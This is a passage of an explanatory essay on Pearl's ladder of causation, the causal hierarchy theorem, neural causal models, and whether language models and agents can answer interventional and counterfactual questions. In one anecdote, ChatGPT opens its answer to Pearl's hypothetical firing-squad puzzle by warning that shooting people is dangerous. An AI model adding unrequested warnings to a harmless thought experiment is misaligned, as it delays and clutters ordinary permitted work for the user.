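# Pearl's ladder of causation and the limits of statistical machine learning

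## What are the three rungs, and how do they differ?

The ladder of causation ranks questions about the world into three levels, or rungs: what we see (association), what happens if we act (intervention), and what would have happened otherwise (counterfactuals). Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a Turing Award winner, devised it, and he and the writer Dana Mackenzie built the opening chapter of their popular book *The Book of Why* (2018) around it. In a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, Pearl traces the idea to the first chapter of his technical monograph *Causality* (2000). Researchers now call it the Pearl causal hierarchy and speak of layers rather than rungs. The ladder became an argument about AI when Pearl used it to claim that machine learning worked only on the bottom rung. A later result, the causal hierarchy theorem,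 formalizes the sense in which facts on one rung don't settle questions on a higher one.

Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate the rungs with a shop whose manager wants to know how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy dental floss as well. She picks out the toothpaste buyers in her sales records and counts how many also bought floss. This is association, written P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. Correlation and regression belong to this rung, where a forecast can be excellent even if no one knows why it works.

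Next she asks what will happen to floss sales if she doubles the price of toothpaste. This is a question about intervention, written P(y | do(x)), which means the probability of y if someone sets x from outside. Sales from past weeks when toothpaste cost twice as much may mislead her. A shortage may have raised the price in every shop in town, so her customers had nowhere cheaper to go, whereas this time her rivals' prices will stay where they are.

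A counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something in the past had been different, such as whether a customer who bought toothpaste today would still have bought it at double the price. The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

Interventions and counterfactuals are easy to confuse, and Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example that shows the difference. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip. You call heads and lose. As an intervention, calling heads rather than tails has no effect on your expected winnings, since the chances are even. But the counterfactual starts from the fact that you called heads and lost. The coin must therefore have landed tails, so calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer.

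### One model, three calculations

A single structural causal model determines the answers to all three kinds of question. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as a set of unobserved background factors, a set of observed variables, one equation for each observed variable, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each equation has the form v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the other observed variables that feed into v, and u for the background factors that do. The arrow replaces an equals sign because the equation runs one way, like an assignment in a computer program. A causal diagram of the model omits the formulas and has an arrow from each variable to those whose equations use it.

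The background factors determine everything else in the model through its equations, so all the randomness comes from them. To compute the probability of an event for an association, we run the equations unchanged under every setting of the background factors and add up the probabilities of the settings that produce the event. For an intervention on X, we replace the equation for X with a constant, leave the other equations alone, and run the model again. For a counterfactual, we first keep only the background settings that fit what actually happened and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, then rerun the model with X changed.

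Pearl and Mackenzie's firing squad example shows the procedure without probabilities. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, and soldiers A and B both fire. Either shot is fatal. If we see A fire, we can infer that B fired too. If A instead fires on his own initiative, we cut the link between A and the captain. The prisoner still dies, but we no longer have any reason to think B fired. Finally, if the prisoner is dead, we can ask whether he would have lived had A refused to fire. His death implies that the captain signalled. If we hold the signal fixed and change only A's action, B still fires and the prisoner still dies. A reporter who logged executions for years would have only two kinds of entry, one in which all these events happened and one in which none did. Nobody could work out from that log what A's refusal would do without also knowing who takes orders from whom.

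### A drug that looks good in the records

Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the three calculations produce different numbers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have hypertension as a symptom, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of those without it. All resistant patients survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. Among the other patients, none survive with the drug, and 30% survive without it. These rates give the following counts for 10,000 patients.

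| | Resistant | Not resistant | All | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 2,150 | 750 | 2,900 | 2,150 |
| Untreated | 350 | 6,750 | 7,100 | 2,270 |

Someone who has only the hospital's records, which don't include resistance, finds a survival rate of 0.74 among the treated and 0.32 among the untreated, so the drug looks excellent.

If we set treatment to "yes" for everybody, only the 2,500 resistant patients live, a survival rate of 0.25. If we set it to "no," 4,000 live, a rate of 0.40. The drug therefore does harm on average, and an official who ordered it for everybody based on the records would make a lethal mistake.

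The counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved the 4,830 patients who went without it and died. Of these patients, 105 were resistant and would have lived with treatment. The other 4,725 would have died either way. The probability that the drug would have saved one of these patients is therefore 0.0217, or about 2%.

These answers disagree because doctors give the drug to patients with hypertension, which is a marker of resistance. As a result, 74% of treated patients are resistant, compared with 5% of untreated patients. Comparing their survival rates in the records therefore attributes to the drug a difference that is partly due to resistance. Resistance is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and survival. In a textbook example that Pearl and Mackenzie also use, crime rises in months when ice cream sells well because hot weather raises both. The doctors' selection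 of patients also explains the 2%, since most of the people the drug could help had already received it. Among those who survived untreated, about 89% would have died had they taken it. The doctors were choosing well, and overall survival under their practice was 44%, higher than if they had treated everyone or no one.

### What an experiment can reach

A randomized trial gives the survival probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40 without anyone knowing the equations. The experimenters assign treatment by coin flip instead of letting doctors choose. In the model, this replaces the equation for treatment with a random device unrelated to anything else about the patient. About a quarter of the patients in each arm are then resistant, so the survival rate observed in each arm (seeing) equals the interventional probability (doing).

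An analyst can also reach the second rung without a trial. If the analyst knew that doctors decided whom to treat based only on hypertension, they could compare treated with untreated patients separately among those with and without hypertension, weight the results by the size of each group, and recover the same 0.25 and 0.40 from the records. But knowledge of how the doctors decide is causal, and it has to come from somewhere other than the survival figures.

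No trial can measure the 2%, because it describes people who went untreated and died, and we can't go back and treat them. Combining the trial with the records gives only a range. The trial shows that 2,500 in 10,000 patients would survive if everyone took the drug, and the records already contain 2,150 survivors who took it. So 350 of the 7,100 untreated patients would have lived with treatment. Those 350 might all be among the untreated patients who lived anyway, or all among those who died, so the drug could have prevented anywhere from zero to 7% of the deaths among untreated patients.

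The intermediate figure, 350 in 7,100, is a counterfactual because it describes what treatment would have done for people who did not get it. Researchers long assumed that no experiment could sample anything on this rung, but Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) prove in *Counterfactual Realizability* that some counterfactuals can be sampled. An experimenter can ask the doctor what she would prescribe, record her answer, and then flip a coin to decide what the patient gets. When the coin disagrees with the doctor, the experimenter has both her natural choice and the outcome of a different choice for the same patient. Under the paper's assumptions, experiments still cannot sample counterfactuals that would need one person to go through the same process twice under different conditions, and the question about untreated patients who died is one of these.

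The extra information can improve decisions. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a person trying to stay under a daily limit on social media while the platform exploits her habits. She stays under the limit on 65% of days if she uses whichever device she is inclined to use, phone or desktop, and on 70% if she chooses at random. If she notes her inclination first and then picks the device that works best for someone with that inclination, she reaches 75%. A strategy that also uses the advertisements she sees reaches 80%. Raghavan and Bareinboim's follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), determines which other counterfactuals can be calculated exactly from data of this kind. For some important ones that cannot, it derives ranges, which the new data help to narrow.

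### Are counterfactuals testable?

In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2000) argued that causal inference should do without counterfactuals because nobody can observe them or check the assumptions made about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. Someone choosing a treatment needs to know its likely effects, and Dawid held that counterfactuals are unnecessary for estimating these and may mislead. He also proposed a requirement he called Jeffreys's Law, that models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inferences. The drug example violates this requirement, because one model may put the share of preventable deaths at zero and another at 7% while both match every record and every trial.

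Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replied that ordinary scientific laws are already counterfactual. Ohm's law gives the voltage a resistor would have shown at a current that was never run through it, and physicists can test the law without difficulty. A structural equation is the same kind of claim, applied to patients. Pearl added that many assumptions about counterfactuals have consequences that researchers can check by comparing experimental and non-experimental data.

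The hospital's numbers support his point. Suppose we assume that the drug never saves anyone. Under the doctors' practice 44% of patients survive, while a trial shows that only 40% would survive if nobody took the drug. At least 4% of patients must therefore owe their lives to it, so we can reject the assumption without seeing any patient both with and without the drug.

Pearl is less convincing on the single case. He takes the question "my headache has gone; was it the aspirin?" as shorthand for a prediction that people whom aspirin has helped once are more likely than average to benefit next time. Researchers could test that by following the same people through many headaches, provided the people do not change in between. But Raghavan and Bareinboim, who work in Pearl's framework, treat a second trial on the same patient as a trial on a new patient, because the patient may have developed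 a tolerance in the meantime. Researchers also cannot run a second trial on a patient who has died.

Pearl also argued to Dawid that if a counterfactual conclusion affects a decision, the decision's success tests the conclusion, and if it affects no decision, a mistake is harmless. Courts seem to be a counterexample. A civil court that asks whether a patient would have lived if given a drug will award or refuse damages based on the answer, but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the court was right.

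So Dawid's objection holds for some counterfactuals and fails for others, and more recent work tends to separate the two kinds within the rung. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) accepts that even randomized experiments cannot falsify many counterfactual statements, but notes that ideas such as fairness to an individual depend on them. It separates the part of a model that experiments can usually test from the part that analysts choose, so that they make the choice openly. Pearl has since granted, in *Causation and decision* (2022), that Dawid's approach is coherent as far as it goes and can handle everything on the rung of intervention, though he doubts that it can avoid causal assumptions even there. He writes that the approach gives up the whole counterfactual rung, including questions about what caused a particular outcome.

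### How the book went down

*The Book of Why* introduced these ideas to readers new to them and provoked disputes. Nick Huntington-Klein's review gave economists a favourable introduction. Pearl called the review perhaps the most balanced account of modern causal inference, while complaining that econometrics articles hardly ever use structural causal models.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, was more divided. He agrees with the book's central complaint that statistics courses teach how to get answers from assumptions but spend too little time on where the assumptions come from, and that researchers who ignore the qualitative question of what causes what can make serious mistakes. He calls the book's examples great and singles out the discussion of smoking and cancer.

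Gelman's anger is about the book's account of the history of statistics. Pearl and Mackenzie describe statistics as having become a "model-blind" business of data reduction, and Gelman answers that statisticians use models all the time. The book presents the problem of carrying findings from one population to another as formerly hopeless, but he lists standard methods that statisticians already had for it, such as regression with interactions and multilevel models. His only complaint about the ladder itself is that he doubts the do-operator makes sense as a general construct, and he leaves the argument for this to earlier posts on his blog.

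## What does the causal hierarchy theorem prove?

Anyone who has the hospital's full model can compute the answers on all three rungs, but researchers normally have only data. In 2020, Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that the facts on one rung almost never determine all the facts on the next.

Two models agree on a rung if every question on that rung has the same answer in both. If they agree on association, they predict the same statistics for the hospital's records, however many patients it treats. If they agree on intervention, they also predict the same results for every possible experiment, including experiments that set several variables at once.

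A higher rung collapses to a lower one for a given model if every other model that agrees with it on the lower rung also agrees with it on the higher one. If intervention collapsed to association for the hospital, an analyst could correctly calculate the drug's effect from any equations that reproduced the records, even if those equations misdescribed how the hospital works.

Formally, among all structural causal models with a given set of observed variables, those in which any collapse occurs have measure zero. Measure extends the ideas of length, area and volume to more complicated sets. A line drawn across a dartboard contains infinitely many points but has no area, so a dart with an infinitely fine tip, thrown at random, has probability zero of hitting it. Similarly, a model drawn at random has probability zero of having a collapse, as long as the method of drawing doesn't concentrate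 probability on special models. Models with a collapse still exist, since a set of measure zero need not be empty.

Bareinboim and colleagues count two models as the same if they agree on every counterfactual. They then describe each model by a finite list of probabilities, like the coordinates of a point, so that a set of models has a volume. They assume finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. They allow hidden confounders and equations of any form.

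### Three models of two coins

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three models of a treatment and a patient's survival. The only background factors in each model are two fair coin flips.

In the no-effect model, the first coin determines whether the patient gets the treatment, and the second determines whether she survives, whether or not she was treated.

In the hidden-benefit model, a patient gets the treatment if her two coins match, and she survives if the first lands heads. The treatment would also save anyone whose first coin lands tails and second lands heads. These are the only patients it could help, but they never receive it because their coins don't match.

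In the opposite-effects model, the first coin again determines who gets the treatment. Patients whose second coin lands heads survive only if treated, and patients whose second coin lands tails survive only if untreated.

| | No effect | Hidden benefit | Opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients in each combination of treatment and survival | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Survival if everyone is treated | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
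| Survival if no one is treated | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability that a treated patient who died would have lived untreated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The records are identical in all three models and show no correlation between treatment and survival. A trial would reveal the hidden benefit, because it would give the treatment to patients who would not normally get it. But no experiment can distinguish the no-effect model from the opposite-effects model. In the opposite-effects model, the treatment saves half the patients and kills the other half, so half survive with or without it. If a treated patient dies, the treatment certainly killed her in this model but did not in the no-effect model.

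This ambiguity grows with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers a system of many such pairs of variables, each of which can follow either the no-effect or the opposite-effects pattern. With 50 pairs, 2⁵⁰ models (about a quadrillion) agree on every experiment but disagree about counterfactuals.

The answers 0 and 1 are certain because structural causal models hold chance outcomes fixed. The second coin has already landed, and it stays as it landed when we imagine a different treatment. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, instead uses models in which chance is part of the process itself. In these models, if treatment affects survival, a treated patient's outcome gives no information about how she would have fared untreated, so her probability of surviving would have been the ordinary rate for untreated patients,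 here 1/2. The diagram and the probabilities then determine the counterfactual, and there is no deeper equation left to discover. People who think some processes are truly random may therefore be less troubled by the gap below the top rung.

### Why collapse is so rare

The first half of the proof shows that intervention never collapses to association. If some variable in a model affects another, we can build a rival model in which a single background factor determines all the observed variables and none of them affects another. With the right probabilities, the rival produces the same records. In the hospital example, we would replace the drug in the equation for survival with the hidden factors that led doctors to prescribe it. The drug would then have no effect, and 44% of patients would survive whether everyone took it or no one did. In the original model, 25% survive if everyone takes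 it and 40% if no one does. If no variable in the original model affects another, we instead add an effect that the records don't reveal, as in the hidden-benefit model.

Showing that counterfactuals almost never collapse to interventions is harder, because adding or removing an effect usually changes the result of some experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping a few outcomes between patients. Some of the hospital's resistant patients would survive only if they had hypertension, because they would then get the drug. Others would survive only if they did not have hypertension, because their doctors would prescribe the drug only then. Out of every 10,000 patients, we take 50 from each group and replace them with 50 who would survive either way and 50 who would die either way. In an experiment that induced or prevented hypertension, 50 of these 100 people would still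 survive. But 50 more people would now survive either way. Almost every model has enough variation between individuals to allow a swap like this.

An exception is a model in which a fair coin decides who gets a treatment, everyone who gets it survives, and everyone else dies. A trial would show this pattern, so we would know that each treated survivor would have died without the treatment. All the patients respond in the same way, so there are no differing responses to swap.

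A small change to this example shows that the theorem implies little about the size of the gap. Suppose 99% of patients survive with the treatment and 1% without it. The share who survive only because of the treatment could now be anywhere from 98% to 99%. That range would hardly matter to a court or a doctor, but it still counts as a failure of collapse, because the theorem is about whether the lower rung determines every higher-rung fact exactly.

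The gap can also be wide. The hospital's records are consistent with anywhere from 2,150 to 9,250 survivors if all 10,000 patients took the drug, depending on what would happen to the 7,100 who currently go untreated. These limits rule out some claims, but they aren't enough for an official to decide whether to order the drug for everybody.

Emadi measures the gap by the number of extra bits needed to specify the higher-rung answers, and constructs an extreme case with 21 on-off variables that are always either all on or all off. One variable is the root, and the other 20 form two layers of ten, with 100 possible arrows from the upper layer to the lower. Every choice of arrows produces the same records, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidate models, and more records would not eliminate any of them. Ten experiments, each switching off one variable in the upper layer, would reveal all the arrows. Emadi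 chose this system to make observation useless, and observation reveals more about most systems that scientists study.

Bareinboim and colleagues draw the corollary that answering questions on a rung requires knowledge from that rung or a higher one. They connect it with the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out." The corollary is best read as a claim about a rung as a whole, since lower-rung data can still answer particular questions or narrow the range of possible answers. The required knowledge can include assumptions about what causes what, as well as data.

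### What assumptions can do

Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem does not prove that causal inference is always impossible. Records combined with causal assumptions can often answer questions about interventions, as when an analyst recovers the drug's effect by comparing patients with the same hypertension status.

The records show that 23.75% of patients have hypertension and 76.25% do not. Among those with hypertension, survival is 1 with the drug and 0.7 without it. Among the rest, it is 0.0164 with the drug and 0.3066 without it. To find the effect of treating everyone or no one, we average the two groups' survival rates according to their shares of all patients:

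P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25

P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.2375 × 0.7 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40

This calculation, known as adjustment, corrects the weights, since about 74% of treated patients have hypertension, compared with 24% of all patients.

The causal diagram supplies the assumption that justifies this calculation. It has an arrow from hypertension to treatment and none from resistance to treatment. So among patients with the same hypertension status, who gets the drug is unrelated to who is resistant. If the doctors also used family history to guess who was resistant, an analyst could do the same calculation and get a wrong answer without any warning.

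An analyst can use Pearl's back-door criterion to choose which variables to adjust for. The treatment must not affect these variables, and together they must block every path in the diagram between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Hypertension meets both conditions.

Even a correct diagram isn't always enough to work out a treatment's effect from the data. If an unmeasured confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome, there may be no measured variable to adjust for. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that share this diagram and produce the same records, but the probability of the outcome if everyone gets the treatment is 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

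Analysts can use the do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, to find out which effects can be calculated from a diagram and observational data. It has three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a "do." Where the diagram allows, the analyst may drop an irrelevant observation, replace an intervention with an observation, or drop an intervention that makes no difference. In the hospital example, one rule lets us ignore the drug when we calculate how common hypertension is, because the drug doesn't affect hypertension. Another lets us replace "do(drug)" with "saw the drug" within each hypertension group. The result is the adjustment formula, which contains no "do."

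By 2006 researchers had proved that these rules are complete, meaning that if the diagram and the records determine an effect, some sequence of the rules will produce a formula for it. If no sequence does, the analyst needs more data or stronger assumptions.

The rules also yield formulas that few people would guess. Suppose an unmeasured confounder affects both who takes a drug and who survives, but the drug works only by changing the level of an enzyme, which the hospital measures and the confounder doesn't directly affect. The analyst can then estimate the drug's effect on survival with the front-door formula, which combines the drug's effect on the enzyme with the enzyme's effect on survival after adjusting for the drug. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) uses the completeness of the do-calculus to prove a broader version.

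### Where the diagram comes from

A diagram may come from expert knowledge or from experiments. Causal discovery researchers also try to recover parts of it from observational data. They usually assume faithfulness, which means that any independence between variables in the data comes from the structure of the diagram rather than from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption rules out the hidden-benefit and opposite-effects models of the coins, because in each the treatment matters but leaves no correlation. A researcher who assumed faithfulness would settle on the no-effect model, and would be badly wrong if the treatment was saving half the patients and killing the rest.

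Even if we assume faithfulness, the direction of some arrows remains undecided. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which X affects Z and Z affects Y with the same chain running backwards. Both can produce the same records. If each link in the chain copies the previous value correctly 90% of the time, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 in the forward chain. In the backward chain the probability stays at 0.5, because changing X does not affect Y.

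Emadi works out how much of the gap between association and intervention various assumptions close. If we know the diagram, there are no hidden confounders, and every combination of values sometimes occurs, then the records determine the result of every experiment. If we assume faithfulness instead of knowing the diagram, a large gap can remain. For ten variables that are all directly linked, each of the 3,628,800 possible causal orders can fit the same records, and each predicts different effects. Hidden confounders can leave a gap even when we know the diagram. But some assumptions about the form of the equations can recover everything, such as assuming that all effects are linear and the noise is independent and does not follow a bell curve.

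### Can anyone verify the assumptions?

If causal conclusions depend so heavily on assumptions, it matters whether data can support those assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) addresses this question for inferences from experiments to counterfactuals. It also responds to a possible objection to the original theorem, that whether a set has measure zero may depend on the choice of measure.

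Their version uses topology, the mathematics of nearness, and also covers systems with infinitely many variables. They prove that the cases in which experiments determine all counterfactuals form a meager set. Roughly, a meager set is made up of a sequence of pieces, each so full of holes that every region contains a smaller region the piece misses entirely.

Ibeling and Icard count a hypothesis as verifiable if some series of tests, on larger and larger samples, would accept it with a probability that approaches 1 if it is true and never exceeds a fixed limit if it is false. They assume that the researcher can sample from every possible experiment. By a known link between topology and statistics, a meager set contains no verifiable hypothesis. In practice, this means that no experiment can verify an assumption that would let us infer all counterfactuals from experiments.

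Even if a thousand patients got the treatment and all of them survived, it might still fail for one patient in a million, and then the hierarchy would no longer collapse. No number of successes can therefore establish the assumption that the treatment saves everyone who gets it, although a single failure would refute it.

Researchers sometimes defend an assumption by arguing that it excludes only a negligible set of models. For a fixed diagram, for example, faithfulness fails only on a set of measure zero. Ibeling and Icard reply that sets can be small in different senses, and that it's reasonable to ask for a further reason to exclude one small set rather than another. This seems right, especially because mechanisms in nature and human institutions aren't drawn at random. A thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady by cancelling the effect of the weather, which is the kind of cancellation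 that faithfulness excludes.

In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim rank types of diagram by the strength of the assumptions they encode. They show that diagrams with stronger assumptions answer more questions but are harder to falsify. They also define two intermediate types for counterfactuals that special experiments can sample, so an analyst who needs only those counterfactuals doesn't have to assume anything untestable.

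### Does a flexible enough neural network escape the theorem?

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that a neural network trained on hospital records may not learn the hospital's equations or the effect of the drug, however large the network is and however many records it is trained on. This is true even though neural networks can approximate any function as closely as we like.

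"The Causal-Neural Connection" defines a neural causal model as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks. Each network takes in a variable's direct causes and some random numbers, and outputs the variable's value. The paper proves that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model gives the same answers on all three rungs.

But they also prove that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies. For all true models except a set of measure zero, a neural causal model can match the records perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions. In the coin example, one set of networks could represent the no-effect model and another the hidden-benefit model, and both would fit the records equally well. Training rewards a good fit to the records, so it gives no reason to prefer the correct set, and a larger network or more records of the same kind would not help.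 *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a corresponding theorem for simplified models of a more detailed system, so describing the system more coarsely does not help either.

Xia and colleagues propose the same remedy that a human analyst uses, a causal diagram, which someone still has to supply. They build the diagram into the networks so that training considers only models with the same arrows. Their algorithm then uses the networks to check whether the diagram and the records determine the effect of an intervention and, if they do, to estimate it.

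## Does the theorem confine machine learning to curve fitting?

Two years before the causal hierarchy theorem, Pearl argued in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (January 2018) that current learning systems could not reason about interventions or counterfactuals. He made the same case in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019).

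1. Learning systems receive only data from the rung of association.
2. They do not contain a causal model.
3. Answering a question on any rung takes information from that rung or a higher one.
4. Therefore, learning systems cannot answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals.

Pearl concluded that deep learning, despite its achievements, belonged in the same category as "textbook curve-fitting exercises." Some researchers objected that deep learning is more than curve fitting, because engineers try to keep a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data too closely. He replied that the choice of objective makes no difference as long as the system optimizes some property of the observed data.

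"The Seven Tools" lists tasks that Pearl thought such systems could not perform. One is to calculate a treatment's effect despite confounding. Another is to work out what a particular man, Joe, would earn if he had spent one more year in education. A third is to correct for missing data when the gaps are not random, as when patients drop out of a study because of their health. An analyst with a causal model of why they left can sometimes recover the right answer.

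The theorem supports the third premise, although lower-rung data can still answer some particular questions. The first two premises describe how people build and train machines, so no theorem about data can establish them. Pearl himself hedged those two premises. *The Book of Why*, in a sentence Tiehen quotes in *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, says that deep-learning systems "will never be able to answer questions about interventions," but this applies only to systems that lack a causal model and learn only from first-rung data.

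### Text contains answers from every rung

A neural network trained on the hospital's records learns who took the drug and who lived. A language model might instead be trained on the report of a trial, which states that 25% of patients survive with the drug and 40% without it. The model still learns only to predict words, but these words state the result of an intervention.

Causal inference requires causal assumptions, but a data set made of text may contain those assumptions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "loop hole" in the theorem. Its example is that temperature falls as altitude rises. A researcher could measure both in many places and use a causal discovery method to infer which affects which, or could read the answer on Wikipedia.

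"Causal Parrots" defines a structural causal model whose variables include causal facts about another model. For example, one variable might be the question "does altitude affect temperature?" and another the sentence that follows it in an encyclopedia. The correlation between the two is an ordinary association, so a system on the bottom rung can learn it, and the sentence it learns to produce is a true statement about an intervention. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares the rungs for a single set of variables, because the system's data are about what people write, while the question is about altitude and temperature.

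The philosopher Tiehen points out that causes and counterfactuals may be unobservable, but the words "cause" and "counterfactual" are as visible in a text as the word "red."

The text a language model learns from can also be wrong. If an official has published a report recommending the drug based on the hospital's records, the model may learn that recommendation too. Zečević and colleagues use this to explain why language models answer some causal questions correctly and others incorrectly.

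### Pearl's concession

Pearl was slow to accept that language models had changed anything. Zečević and colleagues quote a social media post in which he called large models "castles in the air." But in September 2023 his co-author Mackenzie interviewed him for the American Statistical Association's magazine and asked whether AI programs were still on the first rung (Mackenzie 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*). Pearl said that this had changed, because the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text," and text may contain information from the higher rungs. He said he had overlooked this possibility in his proof that observational studies cannot answer causal questions.

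Pearl had asked ChatGPT whether the dead prisoner in his firing squad example would have lived if the first soldier had refused to shoot. It first warned him that shooting people is dangerous. After more prompting, it answered that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner. Finally it gave what Pearl called an A+ answer, that the prisoner would still be dead because the second soldier would have followed the captain's signal, and it correctly identified this as overdetermination. When he recounted the exchange to Molak in 2024, in *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence*, he complained that he had to keep repeating assumptions that anyone could derive from the firing squad story, and he called the whole thing an exercise in prompting.

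This is weak evidence in either direction, because Pearl knew the answer he wanted and kept going until he got it, and both the puzzle and its solution had appeared in *The Book of Why* five years earlier.

Pearl did not concede that ChatGPT had a causal model. He told Mackenzie that it had no structure into which it could fit new knowledge, so anyone who posed a problem of the same form about inoculations would have to start prompting from scratch. Researchers can test this prediction about its behaviour by putting the same causal structure into different stories.

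Wu and Yu conclude in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that language models refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that his theory of causal models is still valuable, including the proposal to equip machines with a causal inference engine.

### Systems that act

Many systems also learn from their own actions. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards that follow, so its data come from interventions. Pearl already accepted in 2018 that AI planners gain knowledge of interventions by acting. In 2023 he told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning stood at "level one and three-fourths." A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another, but he said it could infer nothing about a third move it had never tried, and could not combine what it knew about two actions to predict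 the result of doing both.

Chess is a poor example because the rules of a game are a causal model of the board. A program can rate a move it has never tried if it has the rules, which determine the resulting position, and has learned from other games which features make a position strong. Pearl described such a program, Samuel's early checkers player, in a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*. Such programs support Pearl's view that a model is needed. They also show that a learning system can have one, although in this case a programmer supplied it.

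His point about combinations is stronger, but it also applies to people. Neither a person nor a machine can tell from separate trials of two drugs whether they are dangerous together.

Language models can also act, for instance by using software tools and observing the results. They might know how to experiment only because developers trained them further through trial and reward. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment without ever running an experiment itself in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments.

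In the simplest task that Lampinen and colleagues studied, five variables affect one another according to a causal diagram that changes every round. The player can first set each variable and watch the others, and must then make a given variable as high as possible. The researchers trained a neural network purely to imitate recordings of an expert player, in which variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test rounds, E depended mainly on D. The network experimented, found the new link and used it, and scored close to the maximum. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler ones, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. However, the network had to intervene during the test, because watching was not enough.

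A harder version had ten variables, but only five mattered in each round, and a cue showed which five. The network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

Another experiment shows how language can supply information missing from the other data. The rewarded object always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, so nobody could tell from the rewards which property mattered. The researchers also trained the networks to predict written explanations. Each network later chose objects by the property its explanations had described, such as shape. Pearl had written that a system stays on the bottom rung if it makes no reference to the world outside its data. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide that reference.

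They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. It had to choose objects to alter in order to find out which of their three properties brought a reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two properties, and it then faced a case in which the answer was the third. It could solve such cases only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

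These results depend on training data that include someone's interventions and on a system that can intervene when it faces a new problem. The causal diagrams were also small and free of loops, and Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in more realistic settings. But the researchers correct an assumption in Pearl's argument by separating passive data from observational data, since someone who only reads about an experiment still receives experimental data.

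Molak asked Pearl about this work in 2024. Pearl answered that language models are not "constrained by the ladder of causation" because they copy the causal models of the people who wrote the text, and he called the result a "salad of rumors." That may describe much of a language model's medical knowledge, but it doesn't explain the five-variable task. There, the network copied the expert's method of discovery and used it to find the link from D to E, which appeared in none of the expert's games.

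### Must an adaptable agent have a causal model?

Pearl's other premise was that learning systems contain no causal model. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes must have learned at least an approximate causal model of that environment. This holds however its developers built or trained it.

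The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. In the earlier example of two chains with identical records, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.82 if the chain runs forwards from X to Y and 0.5 if it runs backwards. Suppose an agent wins a dollar for guessing Y correctly, and we tell it that we will set X to 1 with probability q and otherwise set Y to 0. In the forward chain, Y will be 1 with probability 0.82q, so a good agent switches its guess from 0 to 1 once q passes about 0.61. In the backward chain the probability is 0.5q, which never exceeds one half, so the agent has no reason to switch. We can therefore infer the direction of the arrows and the strength of the effect from whether the agent switches and at what value of q.

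The theorem requires the agent to do well under a very large range of changes, affecting every variable in the environment. The agent's decision must not alter the environment, a condition most predictions meet, and the best decision must depend on what the environment is like. The theorem also excludes a set of exceptional environments with measure zero. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the recovered model contains small errors and may omit weak effects. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to drop the condition that the decision must not alter the environment, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up whose title describes such a result.

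Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. They imagine a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the robot is competent, its choice shows which of the two is more likely to succeed. By posing many such either-or goals, an observer can work out how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The error in each of these probabilities is at most

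√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

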